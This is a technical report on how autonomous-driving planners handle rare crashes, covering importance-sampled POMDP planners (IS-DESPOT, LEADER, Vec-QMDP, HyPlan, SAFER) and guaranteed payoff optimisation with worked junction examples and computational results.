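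### Drawing dangerous scenarios on purpose

Luo and colleagues changed how DESPOT draws its scenarios. Their version, IS-DESPOT, uses *importance sampling*. It draws dangerous scenarios more often than they would really occur, then gives each one a smaller weight so that the average still comes out right:

estimated payoff = (1/K) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Vᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ / qᵢ

Vᵢ is the payoff in scenario i, pᵢ is the scenario's probability under the model, and qᵢ is the probability that the planner draws it. A scenario is a sequence of events, so pᵢ and qᵢ are each the probability of the start state multiplied by the probabilities of all later steps.

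At the junction, the planner could put the hidden car in half of its scenarios instead of one in a thousand. Each scenario with the car then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each one without it has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. With 250 of each, the estimate for GO is

0.5 × 1.998 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.002 × (−50,000) = −0.05

which is the correct value. Ordinary sampling also gives −0.05 on average, but with 500 scenarios its standard error is about 71. Importance sampling reduces the standard error to about 4.5, and the planner reliably waits.

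The method depends on choosing q well. Luo and colleagues prove that, for estimating the value of a fixed policy, the best choice is to draw each start state in proportion to

b(s) · √(E² + Var)

where E and Var are the mean and variance of the payoff from that state. A state deserves extra samples if its payoff is extreme or unpredictable. In one test, an agent chooses between two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability only 0.01, but opening that door when it is there costs 10,000. The square root comes to about 5 for the common state and 756 for the rare one. Multiplied by the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, these give 5.1 and 7.6, so IS-DESPOT draws the rare state 60% of the time.

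In this test, IS-DESPOT came close to the best possible payoff with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach that level with 500. A sample of 500 almost always contains the rare state at least once, but the planner also has to get its frequency right. The expected count is five, and drawing two or nine instead changes the estimate a great deal.

Luo and colleagues also tested a simplified aircraft problem. The agent flies across a grid towards a column in which an obstacle drifts up and down, and it gets only noisy observations of the obstacle's position. Each step spent changing course lowers the payoff by 1, and a collision lowers it by 1,000. With 500 scenarios, the average payoff was −4.19 for POMCP, −1.05 for DESPOT and −0.44 for the better version of IS-DESPOT. On a benchmark without rare disasters, importance sampling made almost no difference.

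A poor choice of q can make the estimate worse. If the planner halves the sampling probability of an ordinary event at each of ten steps, a scenario in which all ten occur gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and can dominate the estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by K usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias. Choosing q by intuition isn't very reliable either. For a version of Pac-Man, Luo and colleagues wrote a distribution by hand that made ghosts chase the player more often. The planner scored 317.0 with it, no better than plain DESPOT's 317.9, and 326.9 with a distribution learned from 50,000 simulations.

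### IS-DESPOT on a university plaza

For driving, Luo and colleagues could not collect enough data to learn q, so they raised the probabilities of the three causes of near-collisions by hand. They tested the planner on the plaza where the golf cart had driven, using Scooter, a single-seat vehicle whose top speed in these tests was 1.2 metres per second. The planner drew 100 scenarios and chose an action three times a second.

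One test compared the planners in a staged encounter where a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned abruptly towards a garage. Before the turn, the belief assigned a very low probability to the pedestrian heading for the garage. DESPOT sampled almost no scenarios in which that happened, so it accelerated Scooter, which then had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT sampled many such scenarios and kept Scooter's speed steady. When the pedestrian turned, it slowed Scooter twice and let the pedestrian pass.

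One staged scene is only an illustration, so each planner also drove a simulated vehicle ten metres among six pedestrians in 15,000 trials. IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times lower than DESPOT's, with similar travel times. The factor of four is a rough estimate because both rates were below 1 in 1,000, or fewer than 15 collisions per planner.

They also varied the collision penalty, and raising it hardly reduced collisions. The junction example predicts this for a planner that doesn't sample the crash. This limits how much a designer can achieve by choosing C carefully.

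### LEADER learns where to sample

A sampling distribution written by hand cannot anticipate every traffic situation. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to produce one in real time. The network takes the current belief and observation and sets how often the planner, a version of IS-DESPOT, samples each route that the 20 nearest road users might take. Only the intended routes in the start state s₀ are drawn from the new distribution, so each scenario's weight is p(s₀)/q(s₀), where p(s₀) is the start state's probability under the belief and q(s₀) is its probability under the new distribution.

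Danesh and colleagues train the network and the planner as opponents. The planner searches for the policy with the highest estimated payoff, and the network searches for the sampling distribution that makes this estimate as low as possible. The distribution can change the estimate because the importance weights cancel its effect only on average and for a fixed policy. A planner that uses a small sample to pick the policy with the highest estimate tends to overestimate that policy's payoff, especially when the sample contains no crashes. Sampling the dangerous routes lowers the estimate by reducing this error.

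In one highway scene, a car beside the planner's car is more likely to merge right, away from the planner's car, than to merge left into its path. The network samples the left merge more often, and the planner slows down.

Danesh and colleagues tested LEADER in simulated traffic on maps of a square in Addis Ababa, a roundabout in Swindon and a highway in Singapore. Over 400 runs in new scenes, they report 0.007 collisions per 1,000 time steps for LEADER, compared with 0.014 for a version of DESPOT that gives equal attention to every intention. LEADER also covered more distance, 115 units against 102. The halving relative to DESPOT is more useful than the absolute rates, which look doubtful. At 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, the 400 runs would have to average more than 350 steps each to produce even one collision in total.

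LEADER's model leaves out sensor noise and hidden road users, so it covers the driver who might swerve but not the car behind the building at the blocked junction.

### The same arithmetic for learned policies

A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't search at each decision, but it has to encounter rare crashes during training. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) work out how large the accident penalty must be. If an accident has probability p and payoff −r, and every other run has a payoff between −1 and 1, accidents lower the expected payoff by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, the learner can gain more from reckless overtaking than it loses in accidents. Keeping the accident probability down to p therefore requires a penalty r far above 1/p. The break-even penalty at the junction, 25/p − 100, also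 grows roughly in proportion to 1/p when p is small.

A penalty that large makes the payoff extremely noisy. The variance is the average of the squared payoff minus the square of the average payoff. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average square, and the average payoff is at most pr + (1 − p) in size, so

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + (1 − p))² ≈ pr²

If an accident has a probability of one in a billion and a penalty of ten billion, the variance of the payoff per run is about 10¹¹. The standard deviation is about 316,000, while ordinary payoffs never exceed 1. The learner would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a single policy's average payoff with a standard error of 1.

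Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a run has an accident with probability p, a learner needs 1/p runs on average to see one. They argue that subtracting a baseline from the payoff, a standard way to reduce noise, only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline. They instead take safety out of the reward and enforce it with hard constraints outside the learner.

The argument assumes that the learner drives under natural conditions and waits for accidents. Staging accidents reduces the sampling problem, much as importance sampling does for a planner, but the learner must then correct for how often it stages them.

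### Planners from 2025 and 2026

The Vec-QMDP planner of Jin and colleagues builds its search tree more than 150 times as fast as a parallel version of DESPOT by running many simulations at once on an ordinary processor. It plans in 9 to 14 milliseconds, or 65 including the time to predict other road users' paths.

Jin and colleagues credit this speed with helping the planner detect improbable dangers such as aggressive cut-ins. But the planner uses the speed to explore more actions within the same 64 scenarios. If a cut-in has a probability of 0.01, about half of all searches contain no scenario with one. Frequent replanning partly makes up for this. A planner that draws 64 new scenarios ten times a second will almost certainly sample a 1% event within a second, which helps if the car can still brake in time.

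Vec-QMDP also uses importance sampling, but only after the search has chosen a sequence of manoeuvres. It then draws new scenarios that favour hazardous behaviour by vehicles that may cross the autonomous car's path, and selects the trajectory with the best weighted average payoff. This step can make the chosen manoeuvre safer, but it cannot recover a manoeuvre that the search has rejected.

The speed comes from an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The processor can then solve each scenario separately. According to Jin and colleagues, the main limitation is that the planner gives little value to edging forward for a better view, because it assumes the uncertainty will disappear anyway.

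nuPlan is a benchmark of 15-second simulations based on recorded traffic. On its collision score, where 100 means no at-fault collisions, Vec-QMDP scored 99.36 in regular scenes and 96.76 in difficult ones. The parallel DESPOT scored 98.74 and 96.32, so Vec-QMDP's large increase in speed came with only small gains on this measure.

HyPlan, by Pfaffmann and colleagues, builds on IS-DESPOT and saves time by searching less. A neural network estimates the value of each belief in the tree, and the planner stops exploring a branch when the estimate has high confidence. HyPlan searches 2.2 steps ahead on average, compared with 9.3 for IS-DESPOT. This adds another way to miss a crash, because a high-confidence estimate may be wrong about a branch the planner leaves unexplored. The version without the step that corrects the network's confidence planned fastest and drove least safely. The safest version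 kept that correction and never cut branches short, but it was the slowest.

HyPlan was tested in the CARLA simulator on pedestrian crossings modelled on real accidents in Germany, some with the pedestrian hidden behind a parked car.

| | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOT | 18.43% | 18.94% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| LEADER | 12.64% | 16.67% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
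| HyPlan | 12.36% | 8.04% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |
| A learned policy without planning | 14.64% | 10.24% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |

These rates are high because every scene is critical, so they are a poor guide to ordinary driving. HyPlan crashed only slightly less often than LEADER. It had half as many near misses, but it also took about three seconds longer to reach the goal, so part of the improvement may come from slower driving. IS-DESPOT crashed more often than the learned policy, which suggests that importance sampling does not make up for weaknesses in the rest of a planner. All the planners in this test assumed that pedestrians walk straight to their goals.

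SAFER, a planner by Qu and colleagues that learns from staged crashes, can account for the risk of a crash without sampling one. Every tenth of a second, it scores 135 candidate action sequences, adjusts its search towards the best ones and scores another 135. The collision penalty for each candidate is 50 times the average crash probability that SAFER's neural network predicts over the next 1.6 seconds. A 2% risk therefore lowers the candidate's score in every search, if the network predicts it.

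In CARLA, adding this penalty reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km. Further training on the planner's own driving and extra data on encounters with pedestrians reduced this to 5.5, and the planner still had 16.0 collisions with vehicles per 100 km. DreamerV3, a learning method that Qu and colleagues trained on the same data, had 1.1 collisions with pedestrians per 100 km and about the same overall driving score. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, SAFER crashed in 18.6% of ordinary scenes and 31.4% of scenes with a vehicle placed to cause a collision.

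Qu and colleagues then checked what the network had predicted before SAFER's own crashes. On recorded collisions from its training data, it had predicted a crash probability above one half in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact. But before the 68 collisions that SAFER had while moving in the final CARLA test, the median predicted risk stayed below 0.02 until impact.

Unfamiliar situations and selection probably each explain part of the difference. Qu and colleagues prove that even if a model's errors average zero for every candidate, the planner will on average overestimate the value of the one it picks. The planner is more likely to pick a dangerous candidate from the 135 if the network underestimates its risk than if the network gets the risk right. For the same reason, the planner at the junction pulls out whenever its sample leaves out the other car.

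### From simulation to the road

The physical tests of these planners, with the golf cart and Scooter, were at walking pace. Luo and colleagues report no collisions or near-collisions in Scooter's ordinary runs. All published tests of LEADER, Vec-QMDP, HyPlan and SAFER were in simulation. SAFER also received an exact overhead map of nearby traffic from the CARLA simulator, so its results don't include the errors of real cameras and other sensors.

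Vec-QMDP has four authors from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and BoT-Drive, the earlier POMDP planner by Jin and colleagues, has two from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. BoT-Drive had collisions in 0.81% of nuPlan's regular scenes and 4.41% of its difficult ones. Neither paper reports a test on a real car, and no company is publicly known to use any of the planners described here in vehicles that carry customers.

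Computing time no longer looks like the main obstacle. Jin and colleagues ran Vec-QMDP on a server processor, but they estimate that a chip suitable for cars would be about 2.2 times slower. The search would then take around 30 milliseconds, within the usual 100-millisecond planning cycle.

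## Guaranteeing that every outcome stays above a threshold

Better sampling helps a planner find rare crashes, but the planner can still accept them when the penalty is below its break-even value. Chatterjee and colleagues propose changing the planner's objective. They write that catastrophic events such as crashes "must be avoided even at the expense of expected payoff".

They illustrate the idea with two policies. One yields a payoff of 100 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected payoff is 50. The other always yields 20. If any payoff below 10 is unacceptable, the second policy is preferable despite its lower expected payoff.

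### Guaranteed payoff optimisation

The designer supplies a POMDP and a payoff threshold t. *Guaranteed payoff optimisation* (GPO) means finding a policy σ that satisfies two conditions:

worst-case payoff(σ) ≥ t

expected payoff(σ) ≥ G(t) − ε

G(t) is the highest expected payoff that policies with a worst-case payoff of at least t can reach or approach. The small tolerance ε is needed because planners can usually only approximate G(t). It does not apply to the threshold, so every possible run, however improbable, must have a payoff of at least t.

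With discounting, requiring a payoff of at least t on every run is equivalent to requiring it with probability one. If a run's payoff is below t, then after enough steps the remaining rewards are too small to bring it up to t. Every run that starts with those same steps therefore also falls short, and those steps occur with positive probability.

### Which policy wins at the blocked junction

Suppose again that a crash pays 0, as in the original example. The table compares six policies at t = 5.

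| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst-case payoff | Meets t = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 45 | 0 | No |
| GAP until it works | 37.5 | 0 | No |
| GAP up to three times, then LOOK | 37.4 | 3.125 | No |
| GAP up to twice, then LOOK | 37 | 6.25 | Yes |
| GAP once, then LOOK | 35 | 12.5 | Yes |
| LOOK | 25 | 25 | Yes |

The winning policy tries GAP twice and then uses LOOK. The two attempts contribute 30 and 6 to its expected payoff. The probability that both fail is 0.16, in which case LOOK gets the car across on the fourth step for a payoff of 100/16 = 6.25. This adds 0.16 × 6.25 = 1, for a total of 37.

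The guarantee lowers the expected payoff by 8, or 18% of GO's 45. Ruling out GO accounts for 7.5 of that reduction, and ruling out long strings of failed attempts for the other 0.5.

Raising the threshold lowers the expected payoff. Above 12.5, only LOOK meets the guarantee, with an expected payoff of 25, and above 25 no policy does. When Chatterjee and colleagues simulated the mining-robot version at least 1,000 times per threshold, the average payoff was about 44.7 at a threshold of 0, about 36 for thresholds from 1 to 12, and 25 for thresholds above 12.5.

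The guarantee also reduces the expected payoff more when the hidden car is less likely. If the car's probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1, GO has an expected payoff of 49.95. The best policy that meets t = 5 still averages 37, which is 12.95 less, because neither GAP nor LOOK depends on whether a car is there.

Choosing randomly between two policies doesn't help. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the mixture's worst case is the worse of the two policies' worst cases, while its average lies between their averages. The policy with the higher average is therefore at least as good as the mixture on both measures.

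The winning policy switches from GAP to LOOK after two failures, although its belief about the side road is still 0.9 and 0.1. A planner that only maximises expected payoff can always choose its action from the belief alone. A planner that must also keep every outcome above a threshold has to track how much more payoff it needs to reach that threshold.

### What else the threshold forbids

A payoff of at least 5 means crossing within four steps, so setting t = 5 imposes a deadline. This rules out repeating GAP until it works, although that policy never crashes. With these payoffs, a threshold can't rule out crashes without also ruling out long waits, because crashing and never crossing both have a payoff of 0.

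The designer can separate them by giving the crash a payoff of −C and setting t = 0. A run in which GO leads to a crash then has a total payoff of −C/2, below the threshold, and every run without a crash has a total of at least 0. The best policy that guarantees the threshold is to repeat GAP until it works, with an expected payoff of 37.5.

Any C above zero, even 0.01, has this effect, no matter how unlikely the hidden car is. With the threshold at 0, the designer no longer has to work out a break-even penalty.

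With a slightly lower threshold, the guarantee no longer excludes crashes. Suppose C = 100 and t = −1. If the car tries GAP six times without success and then chooses GO, any crash happens on the seventh step and has a payoff of −100/128, or about −0.78, which is above the threshold. At this penalty GO is also worth more than GAP (40 against 37.5), so the best policy that meets the threshold tries GAP six times and then pulls out blindly. The car rarely gets that far, since six failures in a row have a probability of only 0.4%.

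A designer might instead require that the car eventually crosses, without setting a deadline. In that case there is no best policy. Trying GAP n times and then using LOOK always gets the car across, with an expected payoff of 37.5 − 12.5/5ⁿ. Each extra attempt raises the expected payoff, but repeating GAP forever breaks the rule, because the rule covers every possible run, including the probability-zero run in which every attempt fails.

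*Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) analyses a similar case with a coin toss. A controller that never stops violates a rule that must hold on every run. If it stops after N attempts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ. No finite-memory controller that obeys the rule succeeds with probability 1.

### Late crashes can pass the threshold

At a single junction, a threshold of t = 0 excludes crashes because the car receives no reward before it crashes. Suppose the trip has two such junctions in a row, with C = 100. A safe crossing of the first adds 50 to the payoff. If the car then chooses GO at the second and crashes one step later, the crash subtracts 100/4 = 25. The run ends with a payoff of 25, well above the threshold, because the reward for the first crossing outweighs the penalty for the crash.

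On a longer drive, discounting makes this much worse. The derivation that follows is this report's own. Suppose a car earns 1 for every safe step, with a discount factor of 0.95, and a crash pays −1,000 and ends the run. The threshold is t = 0. A car that never crashes has a payoff of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A car that crashes at step k, counting from 0, has

payoff = 20(1 − 0.95ᵏ) − 1,000 · 0.95ᵏ = 20 − 1,020 · 0.95ᵏ

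| Step of the crash | Payoff of the run |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 |
| 20 | −346 |
| 40 | −111 |
| 60 | −27 |
| 76 | −0.68 |
| 77 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 14.0 |

If the car crashes at step 77 or later, the outcome still stays above the threshold. Step 77 comes after about 26 seconds if the car makes three decisions a second, as the golf cart did. By then the car has collected 19.6 in discounted rewards, equivalent to a single reward of 1,018 at step 77, which is more than the crash subtracts. From that point on, the threshold has no effect and the planner only maximises expected payoff.

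Raising the penalty C only delays the step from which a crash stays above the threshold. Each tenfold increase in C adds about 45 steps, so with a penalty of one billion, crashes stay above the threshold from step 346 onward, which is less than two minutes into the drive.

Discounting shrinks the penalty for a late crash but leaves the threshold fixed, so an outcome that includes a late crash can stay above the threshold. A planner that maximises expected payoff doesn't have this particular problem. When it reaches step 77, discounting has shrunk the crash penalty and the payoffs of the alternatives by the same factor, so the penalty counts as much against an action as it did at the start.

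A higher threshold would work in this example, but only because every safe run has the same payoff. With t = 20, a car that never crashes meets the threshold exactly, and any crash brings the payoff below it. Now suppose the car can also drive slowly, earning 0.9 per step instead of 1. A car that always drives slowly has a payoff of 18, so a threshold above 18 would forbid a safe way to drive. But a threshold of 18 or lower would allow a car to drive at full speed and crash at step 122, because its payoff would be 18.05.

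The same argument works for any finite penalty. Let H and L be the payoffs of two crash-free runs, with H larger than L. Suppose the car can follow the better run for any number of steps and then crash. Let M be the most it could have earned from the moment of the crash onwards, valued at that moment. Then

payoff of a crash at step k ≥ H − γᵏ(C + M)

As k grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero and the payoff approaches H, so a run with a late enough crash has a payoff above L. A threshold that allows the crash-free run with the lower payoff therefore also allows some runs with a crash. Over an infinite horizon, when crash-free payoffs vary in this way, no finite C separates all runs with a crash from all runs without one.

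### Making the threshold exclude every crash

One remedy is to end the calculation after a fixed number of steps, N. The designer can then drop discounting. A car that earns between 0 and 1 per step collects less than N before any crash within the horizon, so setting the crash penalty C to N and the threshold t to 0 excludes every such crash. At three decisions a second, an hour of driving has 10,800 steps and requires a penalty of 10,800. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty would have to be about 92 million for a 100-second drive and a 242-digit number for an hour.

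Cutting off an infinite-horizon problem is riskier than choosing a finite horizon from the start. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to replace an infinite horizon with a finite one, with a small error ε in both the threshold and the expected payoff. For the car above, the paper's formula with ε = 1 gives a horizon of 207 steps. This approximates the payoff well, but only because any later crash counts as negligible. Coraluppi and Marcus had already found that a finite-horizon approximation can't in general come close to the best average without slightly relaxing the worst-case bound.

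The planner can also use a short horizon at every decision, if it resets its accumulated reward to zero each time so that past rewards can't offset a crash. In the example with C = 1,000, this rules out any action after which the car could no longer be guaranteed to avoid a crash for the next 75 steps.

How far ahead is far enough depends on how long a crash can remain unavoidable before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, where the time needed to brake to a stop limits how far ahead the planner must look. They assume that once a crash is unavoidable, it follows within H* steps. A crashed car then receives −C on every later step. If actions have no random effects and

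C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, the policy with the highest payoff always chooses a safe action when one exists. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, C must exceed 0.67 if H* is 10 and about 168 if H* is 100.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) likewise proves that a finite penalty is enough if the time to failure has an upper limit, and that the penalty given by its formula grows exponentially with that limit. These results are consistent with the derivation above. They concern a controller that maximises payoff, so the penalty has to make up only for the delay between a mistake and the crash, however late in the trip the mistake happens. They also assume that an action's outcome is certain. At the blocked junction, GO may or may not cause a crash, so a planner that maximises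 expected payoff still has a break-even penalty.

Alternatively, the designer can make the penalty grow to cancel the discounting. If the penalty for a crash at step k is C/γᵏ, a crash always subtracts C from the payoff. The car in the example can collect at most 20, so C = 20 is enough to keep the payoff of every crash below t = 0, even if ordinary rewards vary between 0 and 1. The growing penalty doesn't affect how the remaining policies compare, since none of them can crash.

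This remedy amounts to discounting ordinary rewards but not crashes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) similarly distinguishes discounted risk, which gives more weight to errors in the near future, from undiscounted risk. It suggests that a program could learn from the discounted measure and use the undiscounted one to check whether the risk is too high.

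The most direct remedy is to forbid crash states, whatever the payoff of the run. If the horizon is finite, a payoff threshold can also be turned into a rule that forbids certain states. The 2018 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues does this by adding the step number and the reward collected so far to each state, then forbidding final states with too little reward. This is a roundabout way to prevent crashes alone, but a payoff threshold is more useful when the designer also wants to limit losses that build up over a run, such as delay.

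### Earlier versions of the idea

Chatterjee and colleagues built on work with fully observed models. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) introduced *beyond worst-case synthesis*, in which a strategy must guarantee a minimum result against any opponent and also achieve a good average against a probabilistic model of that opponent.

Their example is a commuter who has to reach work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but could take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling reliably takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and go home for the bicycle after three delays in a row, which takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58. The winning policy at the blocked junction similarly tries a quick option a few times before switching to the reliable one.

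GPO's guarantee covers only runs that are possible under the POMDP, whereas in the model of Bruyère and colleagues the opponent can also make moves to which the probabilistic model gives probability zero. If the designer gives a pedestrian no chance of stepping out between parked cars, a GPO policy doesn't have to allow for it, but the older formulation can still include it as a move by the opponent.

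Coraluppi and Marcus set out essentially this problem in 1998, for models with hidden states and discounted costs. They minimised expected cost subject to a limit on worst-case cost, which is the same as maximising expected payoff while keeping every payoff above a threshold. Bruyère and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to consider strategies of this kind, and Chatterjee and colleagues made a similar statement about POMDPs with discounted payoffs.

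They also explained why a limit on the worst case can be better than a general aversion to risk. In their example, one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. Another almost always costs 1.01 but occasionally costs 0.01 or 2.01. A third always costs 1.02. A standard risk-averse objective, which gives extra weight to high costs, can select the second action even though the first has a lower average cost (1 against 1.01) and a lower worst case (2 against 2.01). A planner with a limit on worst-case cost would never choose the second action. Someone who cares how often high costs occur might still prefer it, since it costs about 2 only 1% of the time.

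Later work varies how strict the guarantee is. In the 2018 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, a policy's payoff may fall below the threshold with probability up to α, and GPO is the special case α = 0. Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, study fully observed models in which the payoff depends on averages over short stretches of a run. They maximise the expected payoff while requiring the payoff to meet a threshold on every run, with probability one, or with some lower probability. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues this line of research.

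Coraluppi and Marcus's method for hidden states is hard to use over long horizons because the number of cases it may have to consider multiplies at every step. Chatterjee and colleagues' main advance was a practical online planner that enforces the threshold exactly and approximates only the expected payoff.

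## Computing which actions keep the guarantee

Before the car sets off, Chatterjee and colleagues' planner computes how much payoff the car could still guarantee from each situation it might meet. On the road, the planner uses these numbers to discard any action that could bring a run's payoff below the threshold. An ordinary search then looks for the remaining action with the highest expected payoff.

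### The payoff the car still needs

After n steps, a run is short of the threshold by t minus the payoff it has collected so far. Discounting has meanwhile shrunk all later rewards by a factor of γⁿ, so the car has to earn more than that shortfall. Measured from where it now stands, it needs

needed payoff = (t − payoff so far) / γⁿ

At the start this is simply t. After each step the planner subtracts the reward it has just received and divides by the discount factor:

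new needed payoff = (old needed payoff − reward) / γ

At the blocked junction, t = 5 and a crash has a payoff of 0. A failed GAP yields no payoff and the discount factor is 1/2, so the needed payoff doubles with each failure, from 5 to 10 to 20.

### The payoff the car can guarantee

The planner compares this need with F(B), the highest worst-case payoff that any policy can achieve when the true state could be any state in the belief support B.

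F depends on the support, not on the probabilities within it, because even a very unlikely run counts towards the worst case. This makes the method practical. A model with finitely many states has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so a program can compute F for every support in advance.

At the junction, F is 100 once the car has crossed safely and is about to collect its reward. It is 50 once the car has looked and knows the state of the road, and 0 after a crash. While the car is waiting and cannot see the side road, F is 25, which the car can guarantee by choosing LOOK.

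### Testing an action

The planner may take action a only if

R(B, a) + γ · F(B′) ≥ needed payoff

for every observation that could follow, where R(B, a) is the immediate reward and B′ is the support after that observation. The table applies the test to the junction.

| Action | Payoff it guarantees | Needed: 5 (at the start) | Needed: 10 (after one failed GAP) | Needed: 20 (after two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
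| GO | 0, if there is a car | No | No | No |
| GAP | 1/2 × 25 = 12.5, if the attempt fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| LOOK | 1/2 × 50 = 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GO never passes the test. GAP passes at the start and again after one failure, but after a second failure only LOOK passes. Since both GAP and LOOK pass at the start, the search decides between them. It selects GAP because trying GAP twice before looking is worth 37 on average, compared with 25 for looking immediately.

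The belief is the same in all three columns, so the belief alone cannot determine which action to choose. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the belief and the needed payoff together are enough to choose an action, so the planner can discard the rest of the history. They also prove that a policy meets the threshold if and only if every action it takes passes the test, so the filter never removes a policy that could have been the best one.

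By the same test, the car may pull out blindly after six failed attempts when C = 100 and t = −1. GO guarantees a payoff of −50. The required payoff starts at −1 and doubles with each failure, reaching −32 after five and −64 after six, so GO first passes after the sixth. The algorithm enforces whatever threshold the designer sets, so it also permits the late crashes on a long drive.

### A game against an adversary

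To compute F, the program solves one equation for each belief support:

F(B) = maxₐ min_z [ R(B, a) + γ · F(B′) ]

This resembles Bellman's equation for the expected payoff, except that it takes the minimum over observations instead of the average. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the same equations describe a two-player game. The car picks an action, then an adversary picks the possible observation that is worst for the car. The adversary can make any event happen, however unlikely, unless the model gives it probability zero.

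The simplest way to solve the equations is *value iteration*. The program starts with F at 0 for every support, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side to get better ones. At the junction, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Safely across | Road revealed | Waiting with a blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

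A fourth round changes nothing. (Chatterjee and colleagues state that the values always settle after finitely many rounds, but a state that earns 1 forever shows otherwise. With a discount factor of 1/2 it is worth 2, and the estimates 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on approach 2 without reaching it. In such cases the program has to recover the exact value by rounding.)

### Stopping the computation early

If no reward is negative, the estimates rise towards the true values and never exceed them. The computation can therefore stop after any round if time runs out. An estimate that is too low makes the test stricter, so the planner may reject acceptable actions, but it will not accept one that could break the guarantee.

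Suppose the program stops after round 2, when the estimate for the waiting car is still 0. The test then assigns a failed GAP a value of 0 and rejects GAP, while LOOK still passes. The car therefore chooses LOOK immediately and averages a payoff of 25 instead of 37. Stopping early lowers the expected payoff, but the guarantee still holds.

If the estimates are much too low, the test might reject every action. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once the estimate for the starting support has reached t. At the junction, this condition holds from round 3 onward. After round 2 the proof doesn't yet apply, but LOOK passes the test anyway.

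Driving models usually have negative rewards, above all the crash penalty, so an initial value of 0 is too optimistic for them. If a crash becomes unavoidable ten steps before it happens, the estimate after ten rounds still leaves it out, and a planner that relied on this estimate could drive into a state where the crash is unavoidable. The 2017 paper fixes this by shifting the rewards. Adding C to every reward makes them all non-negative and adds C/(1 − γ) to every payoff, so the designer raises the threshold by the same amount. With C = 100 and a discount factor of 1/2, a threshold of 0 becomes 200.

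This is equivalent to starting from the worst possible payoff instead of from 0, and it takes more rounds. With rewards between −1,000 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the program starts at −20,000 and needs just under 200 rounds to guarantee that every estimate is within 1 of the true value.

### How long the computation can take

Most algorithms for these games belong to one of two families, according to *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026). Value iteration improves estimates of payoffs, and policy iteration improves a strategy directly. For value iteration, *Deterministic Sub-exponential Algorithm for Discounted-sum Games with Unary Weights* (2024) gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows in proportion to

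log(W)/(1 − γ) + n

where W is the size of the largest reward and n is the number of positions in the game. Each round takes time proportional to the number of possible moves.

Both are problems here because the positions are belief supports, so n can be very large. A model with only 30 states has more than a billion sets of states. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy can guarantee a given threshold is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can run in polynomial time on every model.

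Many models are easier to solve than this bound suggests. A support can contain only states that look the same to the car, and the program can ignore supports that no sequence of actions and observations can produce. In the junction example, this leaves only a handful of supports.

Finding the best policy under the guarantee is harder still. The 2017 paper leaves the exact problem open even for models without hidden states, because a poor early choice may force the car to play perfectly later, and vice versa. At the junction, for example, two attempts at GAP use up the slack, so the car must then choose LOOK. The paper's planner approximates the best expected payoff instead of computing it exactly.

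### Why the car must be able to see its rewards

The method also assumes *observable rewards*, meaning that an action earns the same immediate reward in any two states that produce the same observation. The planner can then always compute the payoff collected so far, so the needed payoff is a single number. If rewards depended on something hidden, the payoff so far could differ between states in the support, and the planner would have to track every possible value.

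A driving model can meet or fail this condition depending on how the designer writes it. If the model subtracts C when the car chooses GO with a hidden car on the side road, identical views give different rewards. The junction example subtracts C one step later, in a crash state that the car can recognise, so its rewards are observable.

Without the assumption, computing F is at least as hard as the *target discounted-sum problem*, which is to decide whether an infinite sequence of numbers from a given finite set can have a discounted sum of exactly t. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) traces the question to Jean-François Raskin, who also co-wrote the 2017 planning paper. No general method was known when *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) solved a random version, computing the probability that a sequence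 generated by a Markov chain has a discounted sum of t. This doesn't settle the original question, because a sequence with that sum can exist and still have probability zero. A guarantee has to cover such sequences too.

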